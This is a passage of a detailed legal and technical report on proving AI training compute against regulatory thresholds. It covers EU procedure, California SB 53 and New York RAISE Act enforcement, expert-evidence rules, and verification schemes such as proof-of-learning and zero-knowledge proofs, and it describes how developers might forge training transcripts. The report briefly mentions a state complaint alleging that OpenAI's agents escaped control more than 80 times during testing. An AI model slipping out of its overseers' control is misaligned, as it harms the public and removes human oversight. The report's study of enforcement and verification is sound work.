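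Suppose a developer has lost the token log for a training run, and the only firm evidence is that the run used 6.75 million H100-hours. That is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP at 50% utilisation and 9 × 10^24 at 37.5%. Suppose the Commission chose 50% after looking at several competitors' confidential performance logs.

The developer's engineers can see the 50% figure but not the logs behind it. The developer's outside expert can read the logs and may notice that they come from long, steady runs of dense models, while the developer's own run kept failing and restarting. The expert can make that point to the Commission but can't tell the engineers which competitors' runs were involved or how they performed. The expert therefore needs a good understanding of the developer's systems before opening the file, and 21 days is a short time to learn them.

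The outside experts have one week after gaining access to ask the Commission for a version of a document that the provider can also see, or to ask it to admit more experts. The Commission grants these requests only in exceptional cases. In rare cases, it can also withhold a document from the outside experts or redact their copy, if disclosure would harm the document's owner too much.

Other rules affect where the evidence comes from:

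- A third party that volunteers documents is taken to agree that people with access to the file may see them. A cloud company might hesitate to hand over its records on those terms.
- The scientific panel's correspondence and internal papers are outside the file. A developer might never see the estimate that led to the investigation, unless the Commission relied on it to prove a breach.
- Outside experts must tell the Commission if they go to work for the provider or one of its competitors within three years of the investigation's end. Some specialists may turn down the work for that reason.

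### How long the Commission has

The Commission has five years from a breach to impose a fine. If the breach continues, the five years begin when it stops. Each request for information, request for access, invitation to a structured dialogue or opening of proceedings restarts the five-year period, but the total can't exceed ten years. Time when the Commission's decision is before the EU courts doesn't count.

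It isn't clear whether a failure to notify is a continuing breach. If the duty was to send a notice by 15 September 2026 and the breach was complete on that day, the five-year limitation period would end in September 2031, or in September 2036 at the latest if the Commission kept restarting it. If the breach lasts until the provider sends the notice, the period doesn't begin until then.

A developer close to the threshold should keep its token counts and job logs for ten years or more. Article 91 sets no period for keeping them, but a developer accused in 2035 of crossing the threshold in 2026 would have little other evidence in its defence.

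The Commission can reopen a case that it closed on the basis of incomplete, incorrect or misleading information, so a developer that avoided a fine by submitting a false log would still risk one.

### Two different fines

The European Commission's *Article 101* page gives the same maximum fine for every breach, 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For companies with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is therefore more than 3% of turnover, and it reaches 15% at a turnover of €100 million. To impose a fine, the Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently.

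Failing to notify and giving false information are separate breaches, and the Commission has to prove different things for each.

| | Failure to notify | False or incomplete information |
|---|---|---|
| Provision | Article 101(1)(a) | Article 101(1)(b) |
| What the Commission must prove | The model met the condition for systemic risk and the provider didn't notify in time | The information was incorrect, incomplete or misleading |
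| Is the true FLOP count decisive? | Yes | No |
| Likely defence | The provider made a careful estimate below the threshold | The records were accurate, or the error wasn't negligent |

If the invented model really took 9 × 10^24 FLOP but the developer left two clusters out of its reply to the Commission, the developer had no duty to notify, yet the Commission could fine it for an incomplete answer. If the model instead took 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and the developer had honestly estimated 9 × 10^24 using documented assumptions, the developer had a duty to notify. The 30% margin would make negligence hard to prove, however, at least until the developer's own logs showed that its estimate was too low.

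The Commission will often find the information fine easier to justify, because it only has to show that a record is wrong, without having to establish a reliable total. That gives developers a strong reason to answer requests accurately, even when the answer hurts them. The 30% margin for estimates wouldn't excuse a developer that was asked for its token log and sent one with a third of the tokens missing.

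Article 101's ban on false information comes straight after its reference to Article 91 requests, so a provider could argue that the ban doesn't cover a false figure in a notification. The Commission could answer that the wording doesn't limit the ban to those requests. Article 101 also doesn't specify whether a provider that commits both breaches can face two maximum fines.

### Review by the EU courts

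The Court of Justice of the EU has unlimited jurisdiction over fines under Article 101. It can cancel, reduce or increase them, so a provider that appeals risks paying more. An appeal would start in the General Court.

The courts can annul a decision about a model's status if the Commission misread the law or its evidence was too weak, but they don't make a new status decision themselves. The General Court annulled the Commission's decision on Facebook's Marketplace in this way. After an annulment, the Commission could correct its estimate and decide again.

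A designated provider can also ask the Commission to reassess its model after six months, but only for reasons that have arisen since the decision. This could help a provider whose model has fallen behind the most advanced ones. It is little help in a dispute about a FLOP count, because cumulative compute never goes down and an old log doesn't count as a new reason. A provider disputing the count would have to go to court, normally within two months of the decision.

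The General Court is also the first place where the provider could expect to argue its case orally. The court's rules allow it to hear witnesses and commission its own expert report. An independent expert with access to both sides' figures would be well placed to choose between the estimates of 9 × 10^24 and 1.2 × 10^25, but the court rarely commissions such a report.

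## Expert testimony on compute in American courts

In an American court, experts would testify under oath and answer questions from the other side's lawyers, whereas in a European Commission case they argue mostly on paper. No American court appears to have ruled on a disputed FLOP count, so the decided cases on expert evidence come from other fields, such as birth defects, car tyres and dental implants. Any account of how judges would apply those cases to compute is therefore inference.

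### Who can sue, and for how much

Only California's attorney general can recover penalties under SB 53, up to $1 million per violation, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets the state's attorney general seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The law gives private individuals no right to sue. Its original maximums were ten times higher, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

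Both states' penalties apply only to a "large frontier developer", which must have had more than $500 million in revenue, counting affiliates, in the previous year. A startup with $100 million in revenue that trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations would have to publish a transparency report, but would face no fine under either law for failing to do so.

Developers can legally cross the compute threshold. The attorney general sues over a missing document, a misleading statement, an unreported incident or a developer's breach of its own safety framework. The FLOP count matters because only developers with a frontier model have these duties. A typical dispute would involve a large company that published nothing because it estimated its training compute at 9 × 10^25 FLOP, below the threshold.

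Suppose such a company missed one safety framework, one transparency report and four quarterly summaries of the risks from using its model internally. Those six violations could cost it up to $6 million in California. In New York, they could cost $16 million if the court treated the last five as later violations. Neither law explains how to count violations, so a state could argue for more.

SB 53 excuses a false statement that a developer made reasonably and in good faith, but the exception doesn't cover missing documents. A developer that honestly estimated 9 × 10^25 would still be in breach for the missing documents if the true figure was 1.1 × 10^26. Its honesty could reduce the penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation.

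New York requires large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement with an office in the Department of Financial Services and renew it at least every two years. After a hearing, the office can charge $1,000 for each day that a statement is missing or false, so a developer that denied being over the threshold might first contest its FLOP count there rather than in court. The law requires only names, addresses, owners and contacts in the statement, but the office can ask for more, presumably including training compute.

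California would also have to sue quickly, because its general time limit for suits seeking a statutory penalty for the state is one year and SB 53 doesn't set a longer one. The limit for suits under the state's Unfair Competition Law is four years.

### Enforcement so far

The first public allegation under SB 53 concerned safeguards, not compute. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI replied that the framework required them only for models that could also work independently for long periods, and said it was confident it had complied with SB 53. The attorney general's office wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation.

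The state sued OpenAI on 16 November under older laws. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance through the tests that led to the Hugging Face hack. Neither claim requires the state to prove that a model took more than 10^26 operations to train. OpenAI said that the suit singled it out over a problem every major laboratory had found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

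The state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. At that rate, 400 violations would equal one maximum penalty under SB 53. But courts can count very large numbers of violations under the Unfair Competition Law. In 2022 a California appeals court approved about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson at $1,250 per violation. A prosecutor who can choose between the two laws therefore has good reason to avoid SB 53, which depends on a FLOP count.

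Private groups can also sue under the Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other organisations did so in their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Californian courts often let plaintiffs under this law rely on breaches of other statutes. It is undecided whether they could rely on breaches of SB 53, because that statute reserves only the civil penalty for the attorney general. If they could, a private group might have to prove a model's training compute.

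A developer might also argue that federal law overrides the state's. As of late November, the federal attempts to do this were an executive order, a framework and a proposed agency statement, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). None of these is a statute. The FRONTIER Act would let state laws survive if they were more protective than the federal one, according to Rep. Trahan's November summary, as reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The bill would leave generally applicable laws in place, so a case like the one against OpenAI could probably continue.

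### Getting the records

Neither state requires developers to publish their training compute. A California transparency report must give a model's release date, languages and intended uses, among other things, but not its size or FLOP count. The state would therefore need another reason to suspect a developer that had published nothing. An outside estimate could be that reason, because the rules for admitting evidence at trial don't limit what can prompt an investigation.

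California's attorney general can issue investigative subpoenas before suing and ask a court to enforce them. Under *Brovelli v. Superior Court* (1961), the court checks that the law authorises the inquiry, that the demand is specific enough and that the material is reasonably relevant. A request for the tokens processed at each stage of training should easily meet these requirements.

Getting a useful answer may be harder. California's attorney general served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). In its complaint, filed seven weeks later, the state said it had received public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. It also said OpenAI had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. The Los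 Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state still considers some detailed questions unanswered.

Once a suit begins, each side can demand documents and question witnesses under oath before trial, through discovery and depositions. A company has to supply the people who know most about each topic the other side lists. For a FLOP count, the list should include tokens, active parameters, number formats, failed runs and the planned total, because intended compute counts too.

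Developers will object that these facts are trade secrets. xAI made a similar argument when it sued to block a different California law, which requires companies to disclose their training data. According to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), xAI claimed that training datasets and the way it uses them are valuable because they aren't public.

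A trade secret isn't automatically protected from disclosure in court. In *Bridgestone/Firestone v. Superior Court* (1992), people hurt in a tyre accident asked for the company's rubber formula. A California appeals court refused to order disclosure because they hadn't shown why they needed the formula to prove their case. The attorney general should find it easier to show a need for a token count, because SB 53's definition of a frontier model depends on compute.

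Judges usually protect secrets by limiting who can see them, often to outside lawyers and approved experts. In the copyright cases against OpenAI, lawyers for authors inspected training data on a secure computer with no internet connection. In November 2025 a judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations, and a second judge upheld the order in January 2026. A table of tokens per training stage is much smaller and contains no private conversations.

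### Protection for employees who report

SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing a "covered employee" who tells the attorney general about a violation. If the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. Employees who win in court can recover their legal fees, and the reports are exempt from public-records requests.

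SB 53 protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which may not include the engineer who knows the token count. Protection can also depend on the disputed compute total, because the rule binds only frontier developers. An engineer fired after reporting a suspected 1.1 × 10^26 operations could lose protection if the true total proved to be 9 × 10^25.

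California's older whistleblower law fills much of this gap, since it protects any employee with reasonable cause to believe that the employer broke the law. SB 53 expressly preserves it. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so New York employees would rely on the state's general law.

### What judges require of experts

Federal courts follow the Supreme Court's *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), which requires the judge to check that an expert's method is reliable before a jury hears the testimony. The Court suggested considering five factors: whether others can test the method, whether it has been peer reviewed, its known or potential error rate, any standards for using it, and whether specialists generally accept it.

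In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the court allowed judges to reject an expert's opinion when the gap between the data and the conclusion is too large. *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) extended the check to engineers and other technical experts, and let judges decide which of the five factors fit the case.

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence contains the current test for expert testimony. Since December 2023 it has explicitly required the side calling the expert to show that the testimony more likely than not meets the rule's requirements, including sufficient facts and a reliable application of the method to the case. In *EcoFactor v. Google* (2025), a federal appeals court ordered a new trial on a $20 million award because the patent owner's expert had based a royalty rate on licence agreements that didn't support it.

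A suit under SB 53 would probably stay in state court. A state isn't a "citizen" for the purpose of moving a case to federal court, and a defence based on federal law isn't normally enough to move it either. *Daubert* would apply if a developer sued first in federal court to block enforcement, as xAI did over training data.

California's leading case is *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012). Sargon, a small maker of dental implants with profits of about $100,000 in its best year, sued the university over a failed clinical trial. Sargon's expert estimated lost profits of between about $200 million and more than $1 billion by comparing the company with the largest in the industry. The trial judge excluded the opinion and the California Supreme Court agreed. Under *Sargon*, judges must exclude an opinion if it rests on unsuitable material, if the material doesn't support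 it, or if it is speculative. They may not exclude an opinion just because they find the other expert more convincing.

California also keeps an older test for new scientific techniques, from *People v. Kelly* (1976), which requires general acceptance among specialists. New York uses general acceptance as its main test, named after the 1923 federal case *Frye v. United States*. In *People v. Williams* (2020), New York's highest court ruled that a judge should have held a hearing on DNA software that the city's medical examiner had developed and controlled, because acceptance by the people who built a method wasn't enough. The court let the conviction stand on other evidence.

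### Applying the tests to compute

No court has applied these factors to training compute. The table gives the likely arguments.

| Factor | Operation count from records | Hardware-time estimate | Outside estimate from cost or model behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can others test it? | Yes, by measuring one training step and repeating the sum | Yes, if performance logs exist | Only on models whose compute is known |
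| Peer review | Researchers publish and use the formula widely | The formula is public, but a run's utilisation often isn't | Mostly the inventors' own publications |
| Error rate | About 8% between the simple and fuller formulas for Llama 3.1 405B | Within 9% for Beam with measured utilisation, but almost four times too high at an assumed 50% | From test scores, a factor of 2.2 on average and sometimes 5 |
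| Standards | European Commission guidelines and the Frontier Model Forum's brief, neither binding in the US | The same guidelines, with an ambiguous term for utilisation | None beyond the inventors' rules |
| General acceptance | Strong | Strong with measured utilisation | Accepted for tracking trends, not for classifying one model |

A court should admit an operation count made from token logs and configuration files. The main danger is that the expert applies a correct formula to a model it doesn't fit. Counting all of Beam's parameters instead of only the active ones made the compute estimate 21 times too high. Such an error is a reason to exclude the opinion under Rule 702, because the expert hasn't applied the method reliably.

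Whether a hardware-time estimate is admissible depends on where the expert got the utilisation figure. If the expert calculated it from the run's logs, the estimate should be admissible. If the expert took 50% from the Commission's examples, the developer can object that nothing connects that number to this run. A judge might still admit the estimate and let the developer challenge it at trial, particularly if the developer had lost its own logs.

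*Sargon* is a serious problem for compute estimates based on test scores. These estimates compare the disputed model with models that may have used compute much less efficiently, much as Sargon's expert compared a tiny company with the market leaders. An expert who gave low, middle and high estimates and left the court to choose would also have a problem, because Sargon's expert let the size of the award depend on how innovative the jury thought the company was.

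Cost-based estimates are more reliable when the cost is well documented. An expert can get the chip-hours directly from an invoice with a price per chip-hour, then make an ordinary hardware-time estimate. A vague remark like the one about Claude 3.7 Sonnet's cost doesn't provide chip-hours, and an expert who treated it as a cloud bill would come close to the mistake in *EcoFactor*.

Estimates of a model's size from its factual recall would probably face California's extra test for new techniques and a *Frye* hearing in New York. Li's published error rates would help, but other specialists would also have to accept the method. Its most realistic use is as a check, for example if a developer's sworn parameter count was a tenth of the method's estimate.

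Expert testimony can be admitted and still not win the case. In the earlier example, the 61% chance that training compute exceeded the threshold might narrowly meet the civil standard of proof, but a judge deciding whether to impose a penalty would surely ask why the state hadn't used discovery to get the records.

### Testimony already given

No expert appears to have testified in court to a FLOP count for a disputed model. The closest testimony is about policy or individual inputs to the calculation.

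Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed compute thresholds before a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023. He said compute would be the easiest way to decide which models needed a licence, and that the threshold might have to go up or down. He preferred a threshold based on what models can do, which he thought would be harder to write but more accurate. He didn't say how much compute any of OpenAI's own models had used.

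In May 2025, in the federal antitrust case over Google's search engine, a lawyer questioned Eli Collins, a vice-president at Google DeepMind, about an internal document. The document recorded that Google had removed 80 billion of 160 billion tokens when it filtered out publishers that had opted out of AI training. Even the full 160 billion is about 1% of the tokens Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, so the document almost certainly described only part of a model's data. Using 160 billion tokens to estimate the training compute of a model as large as Llama 3.1 405B would give a total about a hundred times too low. But the exchange shows that token counts can come up in open court even in an ordinary antitrust case.

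The music publishers' copyright case against Anthropic shows a risk of using experts who work for the developer. In 2025 an Anthropic data scientist filed a statement about how many Claude conversations the company should sample. One footnote gave the wrong title and authors for a real article because the company's lawyers had used Claude to format the citation. The judge struck out the paragraph containing the footnote and said the error damaged the credibility of the whole statement.

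### What cross-examination would attack

Suppose the state's expert finds that a model used 60 million H100-hours in 16-bit arithmetic and assumes 50% utilisation. The estimate is 1.07 × 10^26 operations, just over the 10^26 threshold. The developer's lawyer would ask where the 50% came from. Utilisation below about 47% would put the model under the threshold, and Meta's published figures for Llama 3.1 405B imply 35%.

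The developer's expert then testifies that the logs show 38% utilization, which gives 8.1 × 10^25 operations. The state's lawyer should ask what the 38% is a percentage of. If the run used 8-bit arithmetic and the software measured utilization against the chip's 8-bit peak, the total would double to 1.6 × 10^26. The lawyer should also ask whether the logs cover reinforcement learning or only the long, steady part of pre-training.

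**What to count.** If every figure were ten times larger, the hypothetical model would exceed 10^26 only if its synthetic text counted. Whether it counts is a question of law, and California courts don't let experts testify about what a statute means. A careful expert would give both totals and explain the difference, since giving only the total that helped the client would invite damaging cross-examination.

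**Public databases.** Under *People v. Sanchez* (2016), experts in California cannot present someone else's out-of-court statement about the facts of the case as true unless other evidence proves it. In *People v. Veamatahau* (2020), the California Supreme Court let an expert identify pills by matching their markings to a database, because the database was general background and the expert had examined the pills.

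Under those rulings, an expert could probably rely on Epoch AI's typical range for utilisation, but probably couldn't read out its entry for the disputed model as proof of that model's compute. The expert would have to redo the calculation from documents or testimony in the case. Epoch AI's confidence labels would also help the other side, since under *Kumho Tire* experts must be as rigorous in court as in their normal work. An analyst who had labelled an estimate Speculative in the database couldn't easily call it reliable when testifying.

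Lawyers can ask what an expert is paid and by whom. As in Europe, most qualified people have worked for one of a few companies, and many may own shares in them. Independent researchers have financial ties too. Epoch AI acknowledged in January 2025 that OpenAI had funded its FrontierMath test, and a lawyer for either side might bring that up. An estimate that an expert published before the dispute is easier to defend. When *Daubert* returned to the appeals court in 1995, the judges gave weight to whether experts had done their research independently of the lawsuit.

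### When the experts disagree

Federal Rule of Evidence 706 lets a judge appoint a neutral expert, whom both sides can question, and California's Evidence Code gives judges a similar power. The best evidence on how this works is still a 1993 study for the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency. In it, Joe Cecil and Thomas Willging found that 86 of 431 federal trial judges had ever appointed an expert, most of them only once. Nearly all of those who had were satisfied. The outcome contradicted the neutral expert's view in only two of the 58 cases where judges reported it.

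That could mean the experts were right or the courts deferred to them, and the survey can't show which. A compute dispute may depend on one number, so the neutral expert would in practice decide the case. In other fields, experts' conclusions can sometimes be checked. In 1996 a federal judge appointed four scientists to review claims that silicone breast implants caused disease. They reported in 1998 that the evidence didn't show a link, and the Institute of Medicine, working separately, reached much the same conclusion in 1999.

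A compute dispute should take much less than two years, since the expert would be checking arithmetic against records. Finding a neutral expert may take longer than the work itself. Two laws California passed in September 2026 could help. According to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, one sets up a framework for independent audits of AI systems, and the other creates a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. Neither was designed to supply court experts, and a registered auditor may never have estimated a training run.

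Judges can also delegate fact-finding to a special master in federal court or a referee in California. A California judge can send an issue to a referee without the parties' consent if it requires "the examination of a long account". The phrase was written for financial accounts, but months of job logs are a kind of account too. No court seems to have decided whether the phrase covers such logs.

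A cheaper option is to order the opposing experts to meet and write a joint statement of what they agree on and why they disagree about the rest, as English judges can. In the 60-million-hour example, the statement would show that both experts accept the chips, the hours and the peak speed, and that their estimates of 1.07 × 10^26 and 8.1 × 10^25 differ only because one assumes 50% utilisation and the other 38%. The judge would then know to ask for the performance logs.

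Australian and English judges sometimes question both experts together, a practice lawyers call hot-tubbing. In a 2016 study by England's Civil Justice Council, most of the judges and lawyers who had used it thought it saved time and clarified technical disagreements. These were the opinions of people who had chosen to use it, and the study did not measure whether the decisions were more accurate.

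Questioning experts together is easiest without a jury. The California Supreme Court ruled in *Nationwide Biweekly Administration v. Superior Court* (2020) that there is no right to a jury in a government suit for penalties under the Unfair Competition Law. Courts have not decided whether the same is true of SB 53. If a jury did hear the case, the judge could still question both experts together at the earlier hearing on whether to admit their opinions, which would probably reveal a mistaken peak speed or parameter count.

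## Proving how much compute one training run used

Cross-examination can expose a wrong peak speed, but a forged training log will be hard to expose this way because the developer wrote the log and usually owns the only records that could contradict it. Since 2021, researchers have been designing ways for an inspector to test a declared training run directly. Some of these methods work on small models, but nobody appears to have used one on a model near a legal threshold or in a legal dispute.

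### Shavit's design

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, asked how a government could enforce rules on large training runs when it doesn't trust the company or country doing the training. The proposed system has three parts:

- Chips save snapshots. At random moments, each chip copies the part of the model's weights in its memory to storage and records a hash of the copy. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters a single bit of the original.
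- The developer keeps a training transcript, which contains the training data in order, the code and settings, and the checkpoints saved along the way.
- Governments track chips from the factory to their owners, so that inspectors know which chips exist. This part is aimed at runs that a developer never declared, which is a separate problem.

Hashed snapshots of the model's weights, logged on the chips, tie the training transcript to physical machines. If an inspector finds a hash on a chip, the developer has to provide a transcript that results in the weights matching that hash. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a 2025 survey, estimated that this kind of on-chip logging was one to five years away.

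A true transcript gives the number of tokens and the model's design, so an inspector can calculate the run's total operations by measuring the operations in one training step and multiplying by the number of steps.

Shavit lists several reasons the inspector can't repeat the whole run. It would cost as much as the original, hardware noise would change the result, and the developer wouldn't want to hand over its weights and data. The developer might also have constructed a false transcript that ends at the right weights, a problem Shavit left unsolved. To protect the weights and data, Shavit suggested using a cluster that both sides trust, with no outside connection. The developer would first give the inspector only hashes of the files, then later load the files themselves inside the cluster.

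### Re-running a sample

The method for checking a transcript cheaply comes from *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), which was meant to help people prove that they had trained a model. In its current form it has four steps:

1. The developer saves checkpoints at regular intervals and records which data it used between them. Each checkpoint includes the state of the optimiser, the program that decides how far to move each weight.
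2. The developer hashes the checkpoints and combines the hashes in a Merkle tree, which reduces them to a single hash called the root. Publishing the root fixes every checkpoint without revealing any of them.
3. Only then does the inspector choose segments of the run at random. *SciCheck* (2026) bases the choice on a number that doesn't exist until after the developer has committed, such as the hash of the next block on a public ledger.
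4. The inspector loads the checkpoint at the start of each chosen segment, trains on the recorded data, and compares the resulting weights with the next checkpoint.

The comparison between a training run and its repeat has to allow for hardware noise. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) divides the distance between the two runs' final weights by the average distance the runs moved from their starting weights. If both runs moved 10 units and ended 0.2 units apart, the error is 2%. The inspector sets the limit on this error by measuring how much honest repeats of a run differ.

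A failed check shouldn't count as proof of cheating. If honest segments failed 1% of the time and the inspector checked 29 of them, an honest developer would have a 25% chance of failing at least once. The sensible response to a failure is to run that segment again.

### How many segments to check

If a share *f* of the segments is false and the inspector checks *k* of them at random, the chance of catching at least one is

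1 − (1 − f)^k

| Share of segments that are false | Checks for a 95% chance | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 25% | 11 | 17 |
| 50% | 5 | 7 |

Suppose a run of 10^25 FLOP has 1,000 segments and the inspector checks 29. That takes 2.9% of the original compute, or about 200,000 H100-hours at 40% utilisation, which would cost about $400,000 at $2 an hour and occupy 1,000 chips for eight or nine days. Dividing the run into 10,000 segments would cut the cost to $40,000, but the developer would have to store ten times as many checkpoints. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, the weights alone would take up 8.1 petabytes.

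The share of false segments can be very different from the share of hidden compute. Suppose the invented developer declares 15 trillion tokens but really used 20 trillion, which puts it over the EU threshold. It could hide the difference in several ways:

- It could train on a third more data in every segment than it declares. Every segment is then false, and re-running any one of them should expose it.
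- It could cut a long stretch out of the record and join the two ends. Only one segment in 1,000 is then false, and 29 random checks have a 2.9% chance of finding it.
- It could drop the beginning of the run and present partly trained weights as the random starting point. None of the remaining segments is false.

Random checks therefore aren't enough. A join usually leaves an unusually large jump in the weights, so the inspector should also re-run the segments with the biggest jumps. To stop a developer from dropping the beginning of the run, Shavit would require the developer to generate the starting weights from a short number (a seed) using a publicly known program. The inspector can then generate the same weights and check that they match.

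### Forged transcripts

Researchers broke the original scheme within months. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, showed how to adjust a data point so that training on it moves a model to almost any weights the forger wants. A forger can therefore invent the checkpoints first and then make data to fit them, using much less compute than real training. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) described forgeries that took little compute and worked across different verification settings.

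The 2021 scheme was designed to stop people with less compute than the original run had used. A developer hiding compute is a stronger opponent because it has the true transcript to work from and, as Shavit points out, might be willing to use as much compute again to produce a false one.

Choi and colleagues make forgery harder by tying the order of the data to its content. The developer hashes every item in the dataset and uses the hashes to generate the seed, which sets both the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one bit of one item therefore changes both. To tailor an item, a forger needs to know what the model's weights will be when it trains on that item, and the forger can't know when that will happen until the dataset is final.

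This defence doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own training data as it goes. The gap is serious because reinforcement learning now takes so much compute.

### What the 2023 tests caught

Choi and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on 8.8 billion tokens, saving 18 checkpoints. The training run used about 6.5 × 10^18 FLOP, and the EU threshold is roughly 1.5 million times higher. They also tested published checkpoints of three Pythia models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters.

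The researchers' main contribution is a test that uses little compute and relies on memorisation. A model predicts text it has just trained on slightly better than similar text it hasn't seen. The effect is strongest at the next checkpoint and then fades. An inspector can therefore run the model, without training it, to test whether the declared data was used at the declared time. The researchers estimate that this takes 1.3% of the original training compute if the inspector tests 1% of the data. That excludes re-running training segments, each of which would have taken another 5.6% in their experiment.

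| Simulated cheat | Memorisation test | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Joining two different runs | Caught, because memory of earlier data stopped abruptly | Large jump in the weights |
| Inventing checkpoints to smooth over a join | Caught with 1% of the data | None needed |
| Adding undeclared data to one segment | Missed | Jump in the weights, confirmed by re-running |
| Training on less data than declared | Flagged, even when only 5% was missing | Re-running would confirm it |

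A developer near a compute threshold would want to hide extra data, and the memorisation test missed this kind of cheating because an inspector can't test a model's memory of undisclosed text. A real compute check would therefore take more than 1.3%, because it involves re-running training.

Choi and colleagues also acknowledge that all their tests would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments. This matters less for compute than for problems such as hidden dangerous data, because adding 5% more data to a tenth of the segments raises the total by only 0.5%. A more relevant worry they raise is that a developer might secretly lower the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, to shrink a suspicious jump.

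### Why the same training gives different weights

A computer rounds after every addition, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the answer. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) gives an example in which adding 10.02, 13.162813186645508 and 0.2 and rounding to 16 bits gives 23.375 in one order and 23.390625 in another. A chip splits each large sum among thousands of parallel threads, and different types of chip split it differently. In the paper's experiments, repeating a run on the same type of chip produced an identical model, but using the same code, data and seed on another type produced a different one.

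One solution is to calculate in 64-bit arithmetic and round to 32 bits after each layer, which removes most of the differences between chips' results. Two chips occasionally still get results on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, so the trainer logs which way it rounded in close cases, and the auditor copies those choices.

In optimistic verification, everyone accepts the trainer's result unless an auditor challenges it. The auditor repeats the training and builds its own Merkle tree. If the two roots differ, the parties compare hashes further down the tree, halving the disputed part each time. With 1,000 checkpoints, about ten comparisons find the first disputed segment. A judge or neutral expert then has to re-run only that segment.

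Srivastava and colleagues tested this by training ResNet-50, an image model with 23 million parameters, from scratch and fine-tuning a GPT-2 model with 117 million parameters on Shakespeare. They used three types of Nvidia chip, and every pairing of trainer and auditor ended with identical weights. Training took 1.2–1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing took 1.3–1.7 times as long.

The rounding log is a big obstacle for larger models. For GPT-2, it took at least 18 megabytes for each step of 512 tokens, or about 35 kilobytes per token. At that rate, the log for the 15.6 trillion tokens Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B would take about 550 petabytes, and larger models require more logging per token. The method also doesn't yet cover training spread across many chips, and in its basic form the auditor has to repeat the whole run.

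More recent work removes the need for the log by making different chips round identically. *Verde* (2025) introduced a software library for this that slowed large matrix multiplications by less than 30%. *OPEN-1B* (2026) used the library to make a language model's entire pre-training reproducible to the last bit, though the main matrix operations ran several times slower than normal. Checkpoints are public for every 100 steps, and anyone can re-run any step on an ordinary computer.

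Exact repetition may eventually help inspectors check reinforcement learning too. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes software that makes a model generate identical text every time. The first version reduced the chips' throughput by about 61.5% and a later one by about 34%, and engineers have extended the software to reinforcement learning. An inspector could use it to confirm that a model generated the attempts in its training record. The Commission's general rule appears to count those attempts.

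### Proofs that keep the model secret

Re-running a segment means loading the developer's weights and data onto an inspector's machine, even if that machine is sealed. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by showing mathematically that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) estimated that proving a training run cryptographically would multiply its cost by about 500,000. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proves each step of fine-tuning, but only when training changes a small add-on to the model. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) instead proves how well a finished model predicts text that an auditor chooses, which takes 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters. That time doesn't depend on how long the model trained, so the proof can't show how much compute the training used.

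In June 2026 Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, proposed a much cheaper design that would prove a limit on compute. It works as follows:

1. Before training, the developer publishes one hash that covers the training specification, the dataset, the starting weights and a maximum number of FLOP.
2. The inspector picks random items from the dataset, and the developer proves that one training step on them follows the specification.
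3. During training, the chips hash six intermediate results in every layer at every step, and the developer publishes these hashes in a chain. A device that the inspector attaches to the network cables separately hashes the messages between servers.
4. The inspector picks steps at random. The developer repeats each one on its own chips and proves that a random sample of the results matches the hashes.
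5. Each proof carries a running total of FLOP, worked out from the secret specification. The proof fails if the total exceeds the limit.

The inspector would learn that the run stayed under, say, 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP. They could also infer the number of layers, but they wouldn't see the weights, the data or the detailed design.

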